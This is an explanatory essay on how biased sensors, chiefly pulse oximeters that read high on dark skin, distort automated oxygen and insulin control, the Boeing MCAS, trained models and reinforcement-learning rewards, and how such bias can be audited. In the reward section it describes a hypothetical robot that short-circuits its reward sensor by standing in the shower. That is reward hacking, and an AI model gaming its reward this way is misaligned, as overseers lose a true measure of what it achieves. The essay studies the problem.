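Staff do seem to leave such a margin. Atakul and colleagues cite the OXY-PICU trial, where children in the low-oxygen group had a target SpO2 of 88% to 92% but a median of 94%. They suggest that automatic controllers could help future trials keep to such targets. That would make the trials more precise but would also remove the margin from the children with the largest offsets.

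It is unclear whether patients with dark skin would be better or worse off overall. The controller removes the accidental margin, but it also reacts within moments when saturation drops. Ward staff in SAVE-O2 AI typically checked every four to eight hours. A patient whose saturation often drops sharply could gain more from the faster response than they lose from the lower average.

None of these trials reported SaO2 by skin tone, which is needed to answer the question. Soydan and colleagues measured oxygen pressure in arterial blood and found no significant difference between automatic and manual control (medians of 97.5 and 102 mmHg), but did not divide the results by skin tone. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary intensive care, in a study of 1,024 ventilated patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center described in VUMC's *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022). When the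 oximeter read between 92% and 96%, hypoxaemia was about three times as common in Black patients as in white patients. CLOUDIMPP uses that range as one of its targets, so a controller could keep every patient's reading within it and still leave the groups with different amounts of oxygen in their blood.

### Automated insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated insulin system links a continuous glucose monitor to a pump, and a controller adjusts the dose every few minutes. Extra insulin lowers the reading, so G is negative. The controller's K is also negative, so GK is positive and the equations for the offset still hold.

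If the target glucose is 110 mg/dL and the sensor reads 40 too high, an integral controller pushes the true value down towards 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. If the sensor reads 40 too low, the controller lets the true value rise towards 150. A reading that is too high is usually more urgent, because low blood sugar can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. A reading that is far too low can lead to ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

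Too much insulin is also harder to correct than too much oxygen. A nurse can turn the oxygen down, and the patient's saturation responds within minutes. Insulin under the skin keeps working for hours, and most pumps can only stop delivering more.

The painkiller paracetamol causes a well-documented error in some glucose sensors, making them read too high. Many glucose sensors contain an enzyme that reacts with glucose to produce hydrogen peroxide. An electrode oxidises the peroxide, and the device converts the resulting current into a reading. In some sensors the electrode also oxidises paracetamol, so the current rises even though the glucose has not changed. With older Dexcom sensors, an ordinary dose could raise the reading by tens of mg/dL for several hours. Dexcom later added a membrane that keeps most of the drug away from the electrode at normal doses.

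Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL, and paracetamol raises the sensor reading from 110 to 160. The controller gives one extra unit to bring the reading back to 110, and the true value falls from 110 to 60. When the drug wears off, the reading drops to the true value and the pump stops, but some of the extra insulin is still active.

Manufacturing faults can cause errors in either direction. In July 2024 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could read too high. In November 2025 it warned that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low over long periods. Abbott traced the second fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. By then the company had received reports of 736 serious adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths elsewhere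 that might have been connected with the fault.

Abbott warned that false low readings could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin. Many Libre users choose their own doses, so the reports do not measure the harm from automatic control. But the Libre 3 Plus also works with several automated pumps, which would withhold insulin after a false low reading without anyone deciding to. Suppose a sensor reads 115 mg/dL too low. At a true value of 180 it shows 65, so a pump that stops below 70 gives no insulin, and the true value climbs. If the controller eventually brings the reading to its target of 110, the screen looks normal although the true value is 225.

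In these cases the larger offset affects people who took a particular drug or used a sensor from a particular production line. These people are easier to identify than those whose offset depends on skin colour, because a manufacturer can print a warning about a drug or recall a batch by its number.

### Flight control and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward on the wing. As a result, the nose tends to rise when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. If the angle becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

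The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Their final report traced the error to a repair workshop in Florida that had miscalibrated the sensor before Lion Air's mechanics installed it.

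The sensor read about 21 degrees too high throughout the flight. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. When the pilots used the switches on their control columns to bring the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds and then moved the stabiliser again. This happened more than twenty times. Pushing the nose down reduced the reading, as in any feedback loop, but the reading could return to normal only when the true angle was 21 degrees below normal. An airliner cannot stay in level flight at that angle.

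A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. Boeing's manual for pilots did not describe MCAS, so neither crew could have recognised it by name.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after the aircraft left the ground, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, but their American and French counterparts thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored the power, the automated flight-control system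 MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned the software. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a threshold that Boeing gave as 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

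The comparison guards against faulty readings, and the other two changes limit the damage if it misses one. The original software worked somewhat like an integral controller, adding another movement for as long as the reading stayed high. The limit of one movement keeps the error from building up.

### How quickly each failure becomes visible

The three systems differ in how soon anyone can notice that something is wrong:

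| System | Example of an offset | Time until serious harm | Evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | 21 degrees | Minutes | The aircraft's movement, the second sensor |
| Automated insulin | 40 mg/dL or more | Hours to days | Symptoms, a finger-prick test |
| Automated oxygen | 1 to 3 points | Uncertain | An arterial blood sample |

The pilots in both 737 MAX crashes knew within minutes that their aircraft was pushing its nose down, but they did not know the cause or have enough time to deal with it. The sensor error was so large and its effect so violent that investigators had the sensor readings from the first crash within weeks, although the model stayed in service until regulators grounded it after the second.

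A person with diabetes has more time to check a reading. Someone who feels shaky while the screen shows 110 mg/dL can prick a finger and get an independent reading within a minute. But people vary in how well they notice low blood sugar, and many are asleep for a third of the day. A manufacturer may need many reports of such mismatches before it recognises a fault in a production line.

A patient whose saturation is 92% instead of 94% will usually feel no different, and an automated controller keeps the displayed reading at the target. The oximeter's error can therefore go unnoticed for far longer than the other two; thirty years passed between Jubran and Tobin's study and the Michigan letter.

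## Models and policies trained on sensor data

People write the rules that a cut-off or a feedback controller follows, but a trained model learns its rule from records, many of which are sensor readings. Sensor error can therefore distort the rule itself as well as the readings to which the rule is later applied. The error can enter training through the inputs the model predicts from, the labels it learns to reproduce, or the rewards that score a learned policy's actions.

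### Random error in the inputs

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will need oxygen, y, and that y depends on the true saturation in a straight line, y = α + βx. The model receives only the reading, r = x + b + e. A least-squares fit gives the slope

cov(r, y)/var(r)

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If the offset b is the same for everyone and the random error e is unrelated to x, then cov(r, y) = β · var(x) and var(r) = var(x) + var(e). The fitted slope is therefore

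β · var(x)/(var(x) + var(e))

If true saturation has a standard deviation of 3 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 2, the fitted slope is 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, of the true slope. If each lost point of saturation adds half a day of oxygen, the model's estimate will be about a third of a day, and training on more patients will not bring it closer to half. The constant offset does not affect the slope, because the intercept absorbs it.

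The flatter slope is the right one for predicting from noisy readings, as long as the patients and sensors stay the same. A very low reading is usually low partly by chance. If true saturation averages 95% and the oximeter has no offset, the best straight-line estimate for a patient with a reading of 88% is 95 − 0.69 × 7, or 90.2%. But the flatter slope pulls every estimate towards the average of all patients in the training data, which may be a poor guide to a particular group.

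*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that random measurement error with the same distribution for everyone can lead to different prediction errors in different groups. In the paper's example, two thirds of people come from a group with an average true value of 1 and one third from a group with an average of 4. The measurement error has a variance of 1 in both groups. The fitted slope is 8/11 instead of 1, so the model overestimates the first group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the second by 0.55.

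The gap between the groups' average errors equals the difference between their true averages times β · var(e)/(var(x) + var(e)). For a model that estimates saturation, β = 1, and with the oximeter figures above the fraction is 4/13. If one group is sicker and its average saturation is 3 points lower, the model overestimates its saturation by 0.9 points more than the other group's, even though the oximeter works equally well on both. Hospital studies have found skin-tone gaps of about that size, so someone who examined only the model's output could mistake this effect for a biased sensor.

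Khani and Liang also added artificial noise to real data on school pupils, law students and crime rates. The gap in average error between groups grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were similar. Giving the model each person's group removed the gap, but people with the same true value then got different predictions if they came from different groups. The analysis assumes that the random error averages to zero in every group, so it does not cover an offset that differs between groups.

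### An offset in the inputs

Suppose developers train a model on accurate SaO2 labels to estimate true saturation from the oximeter reading. The oximeter reads 1 point too high in 85% of the patients and 2.5 points too high in the other 15%, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The model in effect subtracts the average offset, 1.225 points, from every patient's reading. Each group's deviation from that average remains, but the model's slope of 0.68 shrinks it. The slope is slightly below 0.69 because the difference in offsets adds to the variance of the readings.

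| Share of patients | Oximeter's offset | Deviation from the average offset | Model's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +1.0 | −0.225 | −0.15 |
| 15% | +2.5 | +1.275 | +0.86 |

The model almost eliminates the error for the larger group but leaves the smaller group with about a third of its original error. Manufacturers make a similar compromise when they fit one calibration curve to all their volunteers.

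The effect on a model that predicts something else depends on how much weight it gives to SpO2. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that the oximeter's bias has implications for every AI model that takes oxygen saturation as an input, but they do not measure the effect on any model. Suppose a warning system lowers its estimate of a patient's odds of deterioration by 10% for each extra point of SpO2. A reading that is 1.5 points too high then lowers the estimate by about 15%. As with a fixed cut-off, the error matters most when the estimate is close to the level that triggers a warning.

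A model trained on accurate labels can learn to compensate if its inputs contain information about the offset. If it receives each patient's skin tone as well as SpO2, it can fit a separate intercept for each group and remove each group's average error. Without skin tone, it can still give more weight to inputs such as breathing rate if these predict the outcome better than the reading does. To compensate, the model needs enough patients from the smaller group in its training data, and the hospital must keep using similar oximeters. If the hospital replaced the oximeters in the example with ones that read only 0.5 points too high on everyone, a model with separate intercepts would underestimate the smaller group's saturation by about 1.4 points. Abdelqader and colleagues list changes in laboratory equipment among the reasons models get worse after deployment, and say that most clinical AI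 tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

The model may also be able to infer the group from the readings. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell Black patients from white patients using vital signs from their first 24 hours in intensive care. They matched 844 patients in each group on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. With pulse oximetry, heart rate and breathing rate as inputs, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with saturation measured through an arterial line, the AUC fell to 0.60.

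The oximeter readings contained information about race that the arterial measurements mostly lacked, as expected if skin colour affects the oximeter's error. The typical oximeter reading was 99% in Black patients and 98% in white patients, while the arterial values were almost the same, at 97.6% and 97.4%.

But factors other than the sensor's error could also contribute to the difference between 0.72 and 0.60. An oximeter usually produces far more readings than an arterial line, which may give a model more detail. The results also depended on the method. Logistic regression, the simplest method, scored 0.73 with the oximeter, heart rate and breathing rate, but only 0.61 with all four vital signs. The arterial model still did better than chance, so the groups also differed in ways unrelated to the oximeter, perhaps including which patients get an arterial line.

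An AUC of 0.72 is also far too low to identify an individual's race reliably. Velichkovska and colleagues did not measure skin tone or test a model that guides treatment, so the study shows that a model could use this information, but not that any clinical model does. Whether a model that used it would help or harm patients depends largely on the labels it is trained on.

### Labels from the same sensor

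If the labels come from an oximeter, each label is x + b + e instead of x. The model learns the average label for each combination of inputs, which includes the offset b. More data of the same kind only helps the model reproduce the offset more precisely.

Testing does not reveal the problem either. Developers usually hold back part of their data to test the finished model, and the labels in that part contain the same offset. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the oximeter reads 95%:

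| Model's estimate | Error measured against the oximeter | Error measured against SaO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 3 points |
| 92% | 3 points | 0 |

A developer with only oximeter labels would choose the first model and reject the one that is right.

*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on labels of this kind. The system sends weak radio waves through a bedroom and works out a sleeper's breathing from the reflections. A neural network then estimates oxygen saturation from the breathing. The researchers had few radio recordings, so they trained the network on three large sleep studies in which participants wore a breathing belt and a pulse oximeter. The studies and radio recordings together covered about 5,800 people. The average absolute difference between the estimates and the oximeter readings was 1.58 percentage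 points in the sleep studies and 1.32 in the radio recordings.

In the oximeter labels, Black participants had higher saturation on average than white participants. The network's estimates for the two groups were closer. He and colleagues conclude that estimating oxygen from breathing "corrects or reduces this bias", since neither breathing nor radio waves depend on skin colour.

A model can be less biased between groups than the labels it was trained on. Suppose breathing reveals nothing about skin colour. The model then gives people with the same breathing pattern the same estimate, which is the average of their labels. If oximeters read 1 point too high for 80% of these people and 2.5 points too high for the other 20%, the estimate is 1.3 points too high for everyone. This removes the gap between the groups but leaves the average error unchanged. The estimate is slightly less accurate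 than the oximeter for the larger group and much more accurate for the smaller one.

The network received participants' sex and learned to infer their sleep stage, but it did not receive their race, which the paper mentions as an example of an input such a network could use. Race would have let the network learn each group's offset from these oximeter labels and restore the gap. With accurate labels, a model can instead use information about the group to subtract the offset.

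A less favourable explanation for the smaller gap is that the network's estimates followed the oximeter only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.5. A model with weak information tends to give estimates near the overall average, which narrows every difference between groups, including real ones. He and colleagues compared the groups in a chart without giving the size of either gap, and they had no arterial samples to show how much of the original gap was sensor error.

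The labels may also understate how far saturation falls during the night. In two of the three sleep studies, MESA and the Sleep Heart Health Study, Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues found that fewer breathing disturbances in Black participants met the 4% rule. If the oximeters understated some of the falls in saturation, a network trained on the readings would learn to do the same. The network already made larger errors at very low readings, according to He and colleagues, who attribute this to the small number of such readings in the training data.

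### Rewards that depend on the reading

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for the results of its own actions or of recorded actions that others took. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing the action that should bring the most reward over time. If the reward depends on SpO2, the program learns to choose actions that produce good readings, whether or not the patient has enough oxygen.

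*Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) trains a policy for setting ventilators on the records of 10,739 periods of ventilation. Every four hours the policy chooses the size of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs between breaths, and the fraction of oxygen in the gas. Part of its reward is the rise since the last decision in SpO2, the pulse oximeter's estimate of blood oxygen saturation. This part is zero unless SpO2 was below 95% both before and after, because too much oxygen can also do harm. In the version the researchers preferred, the policy also loses 0.75 points for giving 60% oxygen or more, and 0.375 for very large breaths.

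Suppose two patients each have a true saturation of 91%, and 60% oxygen would raise it to 93%. The first patient's oximeter is accurate, so the reading rises from 91% to 93% and the reward is 2 − 0.75, or 1.25. The second patient's oximeter reads 3 points too high, so the reading rises from 94% to 96%. Because 96% is above the limit, the reward is −0.75. The treatment helps both patients equally, but the policy learns to give it at readings like the first patient's and withhold it at readings like the second's.

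A constant offset affects this reward only through the 95% limit. Below the limit, only an offset that changes with saturation affects it, as with the 4% rule for sleep apnoea.

The policy's inputs include the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, which could reveal that the second patient's reading is too high. But using it this way would not increase the policy's reward, which counts only SpO2. Lee and colleagues also judged the policies partly by SpO2, which has the same drawback as in the trials of automated oxygen. In their simulations, 99.9% of episodes under one policy ended with a reading of 95% or more, compared with 98.1% under a model that imitated the clinicians. The variables they list do not include race, so they could not have compared racial groups using those variables alone.

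*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) analysed the general problem of a policy whose observed reward differs from its true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. Averaging many observations would reduce random error, but it would not correct this error because every observation in the shower is too high.

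"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no learning method can solve the problem of a faulty reward sensor without some assumption about the sensor's errors. For any set of true rewards between 0 and 1, there could be a second world in which each true reward is 1 minus its value in the first, but the sensor's errors make the observed rewards identical. A policy cannot tell the two worlds apart, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. In the worst case, every policy therefore falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst policy does. Knowing that the sensor may be wrong does not solve the problem, because if a robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for the cakes might be the false one.

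An oximeter is a milder case, because its offset is usually only a few points. Everitt and colleagues mention the assumption that the observed reward is always within a fixed amount ε of the true reward, but they set it aside because their examples violate it. Where it holds, choosing the policy with the highest observed reward loses at most 2ε of true reward per step, because that policy may look better than it is by up to ε and the truly best policy may look worse by up to ε. But a small error in the reading can cause a large error in the reward. In the ventilator example, the offset cancelled the whole reward for a real improvement of 2 points.

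Everitt and colleagues also show that a program can learn the true rewards if it can check each situation from some place where the sensor is known to work. It can also learn them by majority vote if it can observe each situation from more than 2q places and the sensor fails in at most q of them. For an oximeter, an occasional arterial sample could serve as the first kind of check. A majority vote among several oximeters would work poorly, because skin pigment can push most of them in the same direction and make the majority wrong.

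### Policies rewarded for survival

Developers can avoid a sensor-based reward by using the patient's eventual outcome. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this for a policy that sets oxygen flow in *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care*. The reward is 15 points if the patient leaves hospital alive, −15 if the patient dies, and zero until then. The policy's inputs include SpO2, SaO2 and race. The study used the records of 1,372 patients in New York.

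In principle, this policy could learn to compensate for the oximeter, because the death label does not come from the sensor and the inputs contain some information about the offset. But only 180 of the patients were African American. At the overall seven-day death rate that the researchers estimated for the doctors' treatment, 7.9%, about 14 of them would have died, which is hardly enough for a policy to learn how one or two points of SpO2 should change the oxygen flow.

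Zheng and colleagues estimated that their policy would reduce seven-day mortality to 5.4% while giving an average of 1.3 litres less oxygen a minute. These are predictions from a statistical survival model, since no patient was treated under the policy. In that model, more oxygen is associated with a higher risk of death, probably because doctors give more to sicker patients, so a policy that gives less may look better than it is. The researchers broke the results down by sex, age, body mass index and illness, but not by race, so it is unclear whether the policy would reduce oxygen more for the patients whose oximeters read too high.

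As a routine step in building the survival model, the researchers kept one measurement from each strongly correlated group and dropped the others. From a group that contained SpO2 and oxyhaemoglobin, a laboratory measure of saturation, they kept SpO2. Two such measurements look redundant because they usually agree, but the oximeter's error shows up only in the difference between them. The final model contained neither, though it did use arterial oxygen pressure.

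Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that survival alone is too crude a reward, because a ventilator can injure the lungs of patients who survive. Their reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. They add smaller intermediate rewards for improvements in APACHE-II, a score of how ill the patient is, and in driving pressure, a measure of the strain on the lungs.

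| Policy | SpO2 in the inputs | SpO2 in the reward | Results by race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Yu and colleagues' policy acts partly on oximeter readings (SpO2), although its reward does not encourage good readings for their own sake. The researchers tested the policy on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs based on data from real patients. Such a test can show the effect of an oximeter's offset only if the researchers add one to the simulated readings.

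### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Random error averages out over repeated readings, but it can become systematic when someone compares many options and picks the one with the highest score. That option usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because its random error happened to be favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose a hospital compares several ventilator settings that are all equally good. Its estimate of each setting's effect on saturation has an independent, normally distributed error that averages to zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's score is then too high by the average of the largest of these errors:

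| Number of equally good settings | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then needs less luck to score highest. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper reports that with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the top score is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average, and the truly best option gets it 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best option scores highest 92% of the time. The original paper reported overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

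If every estimate is equally precise and nothing else is known about the options, the one with the highest score is still the best choice, though its score is misleading. When some estimates are much less precise than others, the highest-scoring option may not be the best choice. For example, a setting that doctors have tried on three patients can score highest by luck far more easily than one they have tried on three hundred.

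The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of all the options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the simplest case, the method multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by a fraction, which is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. The same fraction shrinks a fitted slope. If all the options are equally good, the fraction is zero, and the best estimate for each is the average.

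An offset is harder to deal with. Suppose two settings are equally good, but half of the patients given the first had dark skin, compared with a tenth of those given the second. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin, the first setting appears to give an average saturation 0.6 points higher. With more records, the hospital becomes more confident in this difference and shrinks the estimate less.

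Learned policies are prone to overestimating the value of actions because they choose from so many. Yu and colleagues' policy chooses among 13,440 combinations of ventilator settings, and a hospital's records cannot contain enough examples of each. One standard method they tested produced estimates of average total reward above 1 in unfamiliar situations, although the maximum reward for survival was 1. Conservative methods reduce this problem by lowering the estimated value of actions that clinicians seldom took.

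Even so, scores calculated from past records were a poor guide to how the policies performed in simulation. Yu and colleagues compared their own policy and two earlier conservative ones with the clinicians' decisions:

| Policy | Score from past records | Safety limits met in simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' policy | 0.87 | 48.0% |

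In the evaluation based on records, all three learned policies outperformed the clinicians, but only one did in simulated patients, where the limits were on blood gases and airway pressure. Conservative methods also offer little protection against an oximeter's offset, because they discourage rare actions, and the offset affects readings just as much after common actions.

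## Detecting that a sensor is biased

A constant offset cannot be detected from a sensor's output alone. If the true value is x, the offset is b and the random error is e, the reading is x + b + e. The reading would be the same if the true value were x + k and the offset were b − k. For example, an oximeter reading of 95% can come from a patient at 92% with an offset of 3 points or from a patient at 95% with no offset. Taking more readings with the same oximeter would not show which explanation is correct.

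A difference in readings between groups can also come from either the sensor or a real difference between the groups. Black patients in the American veterans' hospitals had higher oximeter readings than white patients, and only the arterial samples showed that most of the difference came from the oximeters and not from the patients' blood.

Some faults are visible in the output alone, such as a reading that freezes or drops from 96% to 60% in a second. Engineers can recognise these because they know roughly how the true value behaves. Detecting a constant offset also requires outside knowledge that relates the reading to the true value. Healthy people at sea level nearly always have a blood oxygen saturation of 95% or more, so an oximeter that averages 92% on fifty healthy nurses almost certainly reads too low. The same check would work poorly for an oximeter that reads too high on dark skin,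 because the display stops at 100% and the offset is smallest at the high saturations of healthy people.

### Comparing sensors

A second sensor that measures the same quantity provides a partial check. Subtracting one reading from the other gives

r₁ − r₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

When two sensors measure the same quantity, subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true value, and averaging many such differences removes the random errors. The result is the difference between the two sensors' offsets. If it isn't zero, at least one sensor is biased, but the difference doesn't show which one.

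Sensors can disagree widely even when both are established products. In the paired glucose monitors that Tekwe and colleagues analysed, one participant's Abbott sensor stayed below 70 mg/dL for almost a whole day while the Dexcom sensor was mostly above it. For some participants, the two sensors' readings of the share of time spent below 70 mg/dL differed by more than 80 percentage points. Someone wearing only one sensor would have had no reason to doubt it. An automated system doesn't always need to identify which sensor is wrong, since it can stop acting when they disagree, as the redesigned MCAS does.

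A system with three sensors can use the middle reading. If one sensor reads 20 units too high and the other two are accurate, the middle reading is still about right. This works as long as two sensors are rarely wrong together. If each has a 1% chance of being badly wrong and the failures are independent, at least two fail in about one in 3,400 cases. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, this rises to about one in 800. If every failure has a shared cause, it is one in 100, and the two extra sensors add no protection.

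Comparing pulse oximeters can miss the error caused by skin pigment because pigment affects them all. If a nurse tries three oximeters of one design in turn on the same finger of a patient whose true saturation is 90%, they might read 91.7%, 92.0% and 92.4%. The middle reading is 2 points too high, but the close agreement makes it look trustworthy. Buying from different manufacturers helps only a little. In the EXAKT study, darker skin raised the readings of all five models by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Comparing the most and least affected models would reveal 0.9 points of this effect, but not the 0.6 points common to all five.

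### Predicting the next reading

A model of the process can partly replace the second sensor. The model predicts each reading, and the residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. Random error makes residuals scatter around zero, so a run of residuals on one side of zero suggests a fault.

Take a water tank with a level sensor and with meters on the pipes that fill and empty it. The prediction starts from the level that the sensor showed at the beginning, averaged over enough readings to remove the random error, and then adds the water that has flowed in and subtracts the water that has flowed out. If the offset was b₀ at the start, the prediction is x + b₀, and the residual is

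z = (x + b + e) − (x + b₀) = b − b₀ + e

The residual therefore contains only the change in the offset since the start.

A common way to spot a persistent residual is the cumulative sum test. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the test can keep a running total

T = max(0, previous T + z − 0.5)

and raise an alarm when T exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time stops ordinary scatter from building up, so a healthy sensor sets off a false alarm only about once in 900 readings. A mirror-image total catches residuals below zero. Ignoring random error, the test gives these results for two faults:

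| Fault | Residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offset grows by 0.1 cm with each reading | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on | Alarm at the 15th reading, when the sensor is 1.5 cm off |
| Constant offset of 10 cm from the start | 0 every time | No alarm |

A simpler rule that triggered on a single residual of 3 cm would detect the drift only at the 30th reading. Neither rule would detect the constant offset, although it is much larger, because the model's starting point came from the same faulty sensor.

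A model that keeps relearning can also miss drift. If it predicts each reading from the previous one instead of from the starting level, the drift adds only 0.1 cm to each residual, less than the 0.5 the test subtracts, so the total does not build up.

Even a clear alarm doesn't identify the faulty part. A meter that undercounts the incoming water produces the same residuals as a level sensor that drifts upwards. The ambiguity is worse with patients, because nobody can measure the causes of a change in blood oxygen as precisely as water flow. Under an integral controller, sensor drift shows only in the oxygen flow, and a falling flow could equally mean that the patient is recovering.

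### Different measurements and later outcomes

A measurement that relies on different physics from the sensor's is less likely to share its error. In the sleep apnoea studies, for example, heart rate gave researchers a reason to doubt the oximeter, which a second oximeter might not have done. But two different quantities seldom match closely, even when both sensors are accurate.

Oximeter readings (SpO2) can be only loosely related to the oxygen pressure in arterial blood. In *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values*, Ren, Zupetic and colleagues (2022) used 9,900 records of ventilated patients, each with an oximeter reading and a laboratory measurement of that pressure. They divided both by the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient was breathing, and the oximeter ratio explained only 21% of the variation in the laboratory ratio. Part of the reason is that haemoglobin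 is nearly full at high oxygen pressures, so the pressure can double while saturation hardly changes. A high SpO2 with a middling oxygen pressure is therefore weak evidence of a faulty oximeter.

Later outcomes can also expose an offset. If an SpO2 of 95% means the same for everyone, patients with that reading should do about equally well whatever their skin colour. If the dark-skinned patients need a ventilator more often, their true saturation may have been lower than the reading. But they may also have come to hospital later or had other illnesses, so a difference in outcomes is a reason to check the sensor, though it doesn't prove that the sensor is biased.

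### Auditing against reference measurements

The direct check is an audit, which estimates each group's offset from readings paired with reference measurements. The number of people it takes depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to find. For two groups of equal size,

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/D²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the errors and D is the true difference between the offsets. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size D.

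| Difference between offsets | People per group, σ = 2 | People per group, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 28 | 175 |
| 1 point | 63 | 390 |
| 0.5 points | 250 | 1,570 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. The right-hand column is closer to what a hospital should expect, because the errors in several hospital studies had a standard deviation of 5 points or more. Many of the bedside studies that found no effect of skin colour had 50 or fewer participants, too few to detect a one-point difference even with the smaller standard deviation.

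These numbers refer to people, not readings. Part of the sensor's error for each person is the same at every reading, so a second pair from the same person adds less information than a pair from someone new. If half the variance in the errors comes from stable differences between people, ten pairs from one person provide about as much information as single pairs from 1.8 people.

The number of people an audit needs also depends on the mix of skin tones. With a σ of 2, detecting a one-point difference takes 126 people if half have dark skin, and about 350 if the auditor enrols patients as they come and only a tenth have dark skin.

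An audit of outcomes would need far more people. If 6% of one group and 7% of the other go on to need a ventilator, detecting the difference with the same power takes about 9,500 people in each group.

The average offset may also be the wrong thing to audit, since it can hide a difference in missed cases, as it did in EXAKT. To detect a difference between miss rates of 16% and 40%, as in the earlier example of patients at 90% saturation, an auditor needs about 51 such patients in each group. If only one patient in ten has a saturation that low, the auditor would have to test more than 500 per group.

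Passing an audit once is not enough, because the sensor or its software may change. Tekwe and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the device, firmware and software, repeating the validation after any important change, and checking wearable sensors against occasional reference measurements between validations.

### When staff choose whom to test

Auditing the arterial samples already in hospital records looks like an easy alternative, but ward staff took most of those samples because something worried them. Consider 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned patients, all with reassuring oximeter readings. Hidden hypoxaemia affects 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. Staff test 10% of the patients who are well, and 60% of those with hidden hypoxaemia because they look breathless. The table also shows what happens if staff are less alert to dark-skinned patients and test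 only 30% of their hidden cases:

| Patients tested | Hidden cases found, light skin | Hidden cases found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Staff choose, equally alert | 30 of 125 (24%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Staff choose, less alert to dark skin | 30 of 125 (24%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| A random tenth | 5 of 100 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

When staff choose, both rates come out far too high. If they also overlook more of the dark-skinned patients' cases, those patients are missing from the records that would show they were overlooked, so the difference between the groups almost disappears and the oximeter appears to work equally well for both.

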